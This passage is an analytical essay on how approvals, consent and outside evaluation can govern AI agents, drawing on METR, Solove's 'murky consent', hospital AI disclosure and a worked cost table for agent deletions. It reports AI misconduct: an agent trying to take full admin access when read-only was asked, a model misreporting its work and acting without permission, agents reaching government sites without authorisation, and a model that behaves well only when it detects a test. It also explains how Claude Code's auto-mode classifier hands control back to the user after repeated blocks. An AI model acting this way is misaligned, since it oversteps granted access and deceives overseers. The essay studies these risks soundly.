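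Two further assessments came out in November, after METR had gained much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that AI could accelerate AI research until people can't control it. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outside reviewer with access can therefore publicly disagree with the company on an important point.

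Redaction was a bigger problem for the companion assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

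### Who checks the evaluator

That right lets readers see where they are taking METR's word. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should have to trust evaluators as little as possible. She writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and judge the evaluator's conclusions for themselves. Otherwise nobody can tell a good evaluator from a bad one, and companies can choose friendly ones. By this standard the redactions in November were a problem, because METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement where another expert might have judged differently.

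Evaluators also disagree about what they should be doing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. Cotra thinks companies' claims are still too vague for that, and wants investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risks and look for evidence. Her approach seems better suited to a field where the company may not have thought of the most important danger. Apollo's would make it easier to hold a company to its claims once they are specific enough to check.

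*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

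The criticism of METR's ties is fair, but excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the few people who understand how advanced models are trained and tested, because they have worked at the companies or know people who do. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it, which excludes financial conflicts but not friendships. A law could do more about evaluators' lack of authority than about their friendships, by guaranteeing them access and letting a public body act on their findings. Apollo Research does not ask for a law, but it similarly says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight.

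None of this would help an evaluator who could no longer understand the models. METR's reassurance in October rested mostly on what the models could not yet do. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. As models improve, their limited ability becomes a weaker argument for safety, and the case has to rest on safeguards and training, the part of Anthropic's argument that METR trusted less. Evaluators can use AI systems to help them, but those systems have the weaknesses of AI judges. If the gap ever becomes radical in Rost's sense, employee-like access will give evaluators a great deal of information they cannot assess.

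### Letting the AI decide

If the most competent body available is an AI system, one could let it decide. This idea caused a public argument in November 2026. On 25 November, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

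Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. In their public statements, the three executives agree that people should stay in charge, but they have said much less about which decisions count as tasks.

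Writing about governments in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. His test can also be applied to software. A driver already has reason to arrive safely. If her car's software causes fewer accidents than she does, she serves that reason better by letting it drive, and she loses some of the benefit if she takes the wheel whenever she disagrees with it.

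Raz also recognised that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A patient's choice about surgery is one of these, which is why the courts let her choose badly. The programmer has no similar claim to decide for herself what happens to her employer's files. If an agent makes better deletion decisions than she can, judged by what the company and its customers have reason to want, Raz's condition favours letting it decide. Whether to keep the complaints is a harder question, because the customers and the company want different things, and a directive that served one side's reasons could work against the other's.

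People also need some way to know that the condition holds. Raz later accepted that nobody can reliably follow a legitimate authority without reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority. Crash statistics can provide a basis for such beliefs about a self-driving car, because crashes are frequent and easy to recognise. An AI system that set a country's policy on pensions or war would produce few results to count, and people might argue for decades about whether those results were good.

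## Limiting what a poorly informed approval permits

Often a more competent body isn't available, or nobody can tell whether a body is competent, so the decision stays with someone who doesn't understand the system. A law or a company can then limit what that person's approval allows, because a careless approval does less harm if it permits little and someone can undo it.

### Consent as a weak licence

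Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), proposes limiting what poorly informed consent permits in privacy law. He starts from the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent is a kind of moral magic that "turns a trespass into a dinner party". With a person's consent, a company may do things with her data that would otherwise be wrong or illegal. Solove thinks consent should have this power only if she is informed, free from coercion and undue manipulation, and able to weigh the risks. He argues that people rarely meet these conditions when they agree to the use of their data.

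Neither silence under notice-and-consent nor a click under the GDPR shows that a person understood what she agreed to. Thousands of organisations now ask for her consent, and their privacy policies are getting longer. The policies of the 20 most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018, 58% more than those McDonald and Cranor had studied ten years earlier. Solove concludes that consent becomes less reliable as privacy law relies on it more.

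If legislators abolished consent, officials would have to decide in advance which uses of data to allow in countless changing situations. People who gladly trade their data for a discount or a free service would lose that choice. Solove adds that people make most decisions with poor information and under some influence, so a law that refused to recognize any flawed choice would leave them with few choices.

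He thinks trying to perfect consent can make matters worse. Opt-in rules leave people about as ignorant as before, but they give the company documented consent, which may embolden it to use the data more aggressively. Quantcast's announcement that over 90% of users consented is consistent with this, though nobody knows how the company would have behaved without their consent.

Solove proposes instead that the law treat most privacy consent as a fiction and therefore give it little force. He calls this "murky consent", a category between consent and refusal. It gives the company a weak licence to use personal data, limited in scope and duration. The person can revoke the licence, and a regulator or court can declare it invalid.

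It also takes on four duties, regardless of what the person agreed to. It must ask for consent in a way that suits the risk, so a notice may be enough for a trivial use, while a dangerous one calls for warnings and steps that slow people down. It must not use the data in ways people would not reasonably expect. It must put their interests before its own, a fiduciary duty like the one Balkin proposed. And it must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

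Suppose a user clicks "accept" when a weather app asks for her location, and the app's policy also permits the company to sell data about her movements to data brokers. Under murky consent, the company could use her location for the forecast, but the sale would probably breach the duties about expectations and loyalty, even if the policy described it clearly. To sell the data, the company would need some other legal basis or real consent, which Solove expects to be hard to get.

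### Paternalism, uncertainty and lost choices

Murky consent lets a regulator overrule an adult who agreed to something, which looks paternalistic. Solove replies that the law already overrules consent when the risks are unreasonable. People cannot consent to buying tainted food, for example, although they may become firefighters or eat unhealthy food. He would not void every choice that leaves someone worse off, since reasonable people buy lottery tickets. Elsewhere in the article, he writes that murky consent should be invalid if it is "a bad deal", a broader test that would give regulators far more power and is harder to defend than the unreasonable-risk test.

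The charge of paternalism also has less force when the user made no real choice. A court that strikes out a term she never read does not override her judgement about it. The charge still applies if a user read the term, understood it and wanted the bargain. Solove's allowance for real consent protects such a user in principle, but a company may not bother to set up a separate procedure for so few people. The duty of loyalty could restrict her choices further. Taken literally, it might rule out free services funded by targeted advertising, even though Solove accepts that some people want them.

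Businesses can object that they would not know in advance whether a use of data was lawful. Solove intends this uncertainty. He wants companies to handle data as if they were "walking a minefield", because their use of it puts other people at risk, and he would let regulators and courts decide case by case what is reasonable. But the uncertainty would also discourage harmless uses. A small charity that could not afford lawyers or a fine might abandon a useful project that a large company could pursue. Negligence law relies on a similar standard of reasonableness and has become more predictable as courts have decided cases, so the problem would probably be worst in the early years.

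If most apps sell location data, people may come to expect it, and the duty about reasonable expectations will then protect them less. Solove ties this duty to social norms instead of what each user believes, but norms can follow business practice too. All four duties also depend on regulators to enforce them. If the regulator is weak, companies could keep the benefit of the click, ask for it less often, and ignore the duties.

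### Limits the law already sets

Courts cannot know what millions of customers were thinking when they clicked "agree", so contract law relies mainly on outward signs of agreement. EU law compensates by limiting what the contract may contain. Under a 1993 directive, a term the consumer did not negotiate does not bind her if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the Court of Justice told national courts to consider whether a lender dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the borrower would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Solove wants regulators to ask a similar question about data.

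The directive also partly addresses the worry about paternalism by barring courts from reviewing the price or main subject of a contract for fairness if the company stated them in plain language. Customers can usually judge those for themselves, so the law protects them mainly against clauses they are unlikely to read. When a court finds a term unfair, it generally must strike it out rather than revise it to make it fair. The Court of Justice reasoned in 2012 that revising unfair terms would weaken the deterrent, because companies would then risk little by including them.

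Other rules limit what a valid consent covers and how long it lasts. The GDPR requires companies to collect data for specified purposes, not to reuse it for incompatible ones, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. In the United States, a video privacy law used to require a customer's consent each time a company disclosed what she had watched. Netflix wanted its users to share their viewing automatically on social media, and in 2012 Congress allowed a single consent to cover every video for up to two years. Solove cites William McGeveran's argument that being asked about each film would make people think about whether to share it, and that with a blanket consent they reveal some they would have kept private. The two-year limit at least ensures that a consent given without thought expires.

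An expiry date on consent protects people who would never use their right to withdraw. To withdraw, a person has to remember that she agreed, realise that she no longer wants to share her data, and find the setting. Consent with an expiry date ends without any of these steps. Neither expiry nor withdrawal recovers data that the company has already passed to someone else.

Some laws prohibit certain practices even when the person consents. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law lets a company collect someone's fingerprint with her written release, but forbids it to sell the fingerprint even if she agrees. The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a worker consents, so no one has to decide whether someone who needs the job could have refused.

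### Which hospital AI tools need consent

Hospitals also use too much software to hold a consent discussion about every tool. In September 2025, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that hospitals decide what to tell patients by assessing a tool's risk of causing physical harm and patients' ability to act on the information, such as by opting out or watching for mistakes. If both are high, the hospital would ask for consent. If only one is high, it would notify patients, and if neither is, it would not need to tell them.

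*Consent All the Way Down* (2026), a commentary from Stanford Law School, objects that the scheme relies on human review that its own designers describe as unreliable. Mello, Char and Xu judge the risk that remains after a clinician has had a chance to catch the tool's errors, but they acknowledge that clinicians may lack time, defer to the machine or not know its weaknesses. The commentary concludes that some tools will be placed in the "neither" group on the basis of checks that do not work, and that the scheme offers no way to tell which ones.

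Suppose a tool is wrong about 20 patients in every 1,000. If clinicians catch 18 of the errors, two reach patients, and the hospital might reasonably say nothing. If they catch only eight, 12 reach patients. Mello, Char and Xu acknowledge that clinicians' review can fail, and they ask hospitals to estimate how many errors it will catch. The classification depends on that number, which many hospitals have not measured. The commentary cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal process for approving AI tools. A hospital that cannot do the assessment also has a reason to choose "neither", because that option requires no further work.

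The commentary's other main criticism is that patients may not be able to do what the scheme expects of them. Mello, Char and Xu would have hospitals tell patients when AI drafted an email, so that they can question anything odd, and they suggest that a patient's daughter might check an AI-written nursing note for errors. They also argue against telling patients about everything, because patients are already overloaded. These positions are compatible if hospitals send few notices. But the daughter can spot a mistake only if she knows enough about medicine, and the commentary is right that the scheme gives no reason to think she does.

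Disclosure can also do harm. Patients in one line of research found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated them significantly lower after learning that AI was involved. Some patients may also refuse a tool that would have improved their care. The commentary accepts this but objects to applying evidence about particular uses, such as messages and mammograms, to every tool a hospital might prefer not to disclose.

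The commentary proposes that someone competent should evaluate the tools on patients' behalf, but admits that such intermediaries do not yet exist in healthcare. Solove's approach suggests a more modest change, though neither he nor the commentary applies it here. The scheme's three groups resemble his first duty, which is to match the way of asking to the risk. But even for a tool it never mentioned to patients, the hospital would also have to test how often clinicians catch the tool's errors, and stop using it if the risk proved unreasonable. Hospitals already owe their patients a duty of care, so they are not free to do as they like with tools in the "neither" group, but a patient who never learns about a tool is unlikely to hold them to that duty.

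### The same mistake under two kinds of approval

Solove writes only about privacy, so applying his argument to the programmer's approvals is an inference. Her approval could cover one folder instead of the whole server, expire at the end of the day, and let the agent move files to other storage but not destroy them.

Suppose that over a year the agent proposes to clear 50 folders, five of which contain something the company needs. Losing one of the five for good costs €10,000. The programmer approves harmful requests 86% of the time, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. With a broad standing approval, she decides once about all 50 folders, and the agent deletes them permanently. The expected loss is

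0.86 × 5 × €10,000 = €43,000.

With narrow approvals, she decides about each folder separately, and the agent keeps the files for 30 days before deleting them. Suppose the company notices nine out of ten mistakes in that time and can put each right for €200. A wrongly cleared folder then costs, on average,

0.9 × €200 + 0.1 × €10,000 = €1,180,

and the expected loss for the year falls to about €5,070. The table adds a narrow approval without the 30 days, and two other reviewers: one that approves 11% of harmful requests, like Anthropic's classifier, and one that approves everything.

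| Type of approval | Approves 86% of harmful requests | Approves 11% | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all 50 folders, permanent deletion | €43,000 | €5,500 | €50,000 |
| One per folder, permanent deletion | €43,000 | €5,500 | €50,000 |
| One per folder, recoverable for 30 days | €5,070 | €650 | €5,900 |

Asking about each folder separately does not change the average loss if the programmer's error rate stays the same. The chance of losing all five folders falls from 86% to 47%, but she is almost certain to lose at least one. Making the files recoverable does reduce the average loss. Someone who approves everything without reading loses less with recoverable files than the programmer does with permanent deletion. To match that result with permanent deletion, she would have to catch 88% of the harmful requests.

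The company could therefore get the same average loss by asking her once about all 50 folders, instead of 50 times, and keeping the files for 30 days. Narrow scope is still useful if the agent might go beyond the job, or if she can stop it after the first mistake. Neither benefit appears in this example because both approvals cover the same folders and she never changes her mind.

The expected loss depends on how many mistakes the company notices in time, and rises to about €30,000 if it notices only three in ten. A file that payroll opens once a year has to be held for more than 30 days, and the company also has to pay for the storage. Some actions have no equivalent of a holding folder. If the agent sends customer records to an outside address, the company cannot get them back by reversing its decision.

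### Actions the automated check will not approve

According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. A company can add its own prohibitions, which hold even when its employees ask for an exception.

Auto mode also suspends standing permissions that are broad enough to run almost any code, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Otherwise, the agent could use an old approval to bypass the classifier. The permissions take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

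The classifier can also enforce the limits of a request. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier identified this as much more access than the person had requested. Purpose limits in privacy law work similarly, since permission to use data for one purpose does not extend to every other use the company could make of it.

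These prohibitions are weaker than a legal ban. The classifier has to detect a forbidden transfer before it can block it, and the user can always leave auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can make no progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may approve most of what she sees. For an action that nobody should approve, a company could instead withhold the password or network access it requires, so that preventing it wouldn't depend on the classifier or the user spotting the danger.

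### A release that OpenAI cancelled

A developer can also refuse to release a model, whatever risks its users would accept. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports for the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also describes the model exceeding its instructions without checking back.

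Limits on the user's approval would not work well against these two faults. If the agent misreports what it deleted, the programmer may not look for the missing files while she can still recover them. If it acts without asking, it does not matter how narrow her last approval was. She could still rely on technical barriers, but not every user has them. That is a reason for the developer to set a minimum standard before anyone else has to decide.

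It is less clear how firmly such a standard binds OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. AiNews quotes another clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These rules concern capabilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of its behaviour, so they may not have determined the outcome.

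Solove compares privacy regulation with the US Food and Drug Administration, which must find that a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks before patients can choose it. The agency does not sell the drugs it reviews, whereas OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and stood to earn money from the model. OpenAI still gave up a launch, but in 2025 it had released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

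OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, so one cancelled release is weak evidence of how it would act under less scrutiny. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Its announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

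OpenAI has also been adding checks before release. It introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and could block GPT-6 Astra even from internal use. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a shared feature of developers' policies. When training, internal use and release have separate checks, passing one permits only that stage, and the developer can still withhold approval for the next.

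A fixed standard stops a confident or hurried manager from approving a model too easily, but somebody still has to measure whether the model meets it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The company acknowledges that each has shortcomings. The tests detected dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that behaved honestly only when it recognised a test could meet the same standard. Its users would then depend on the limits they had placed on its actions.
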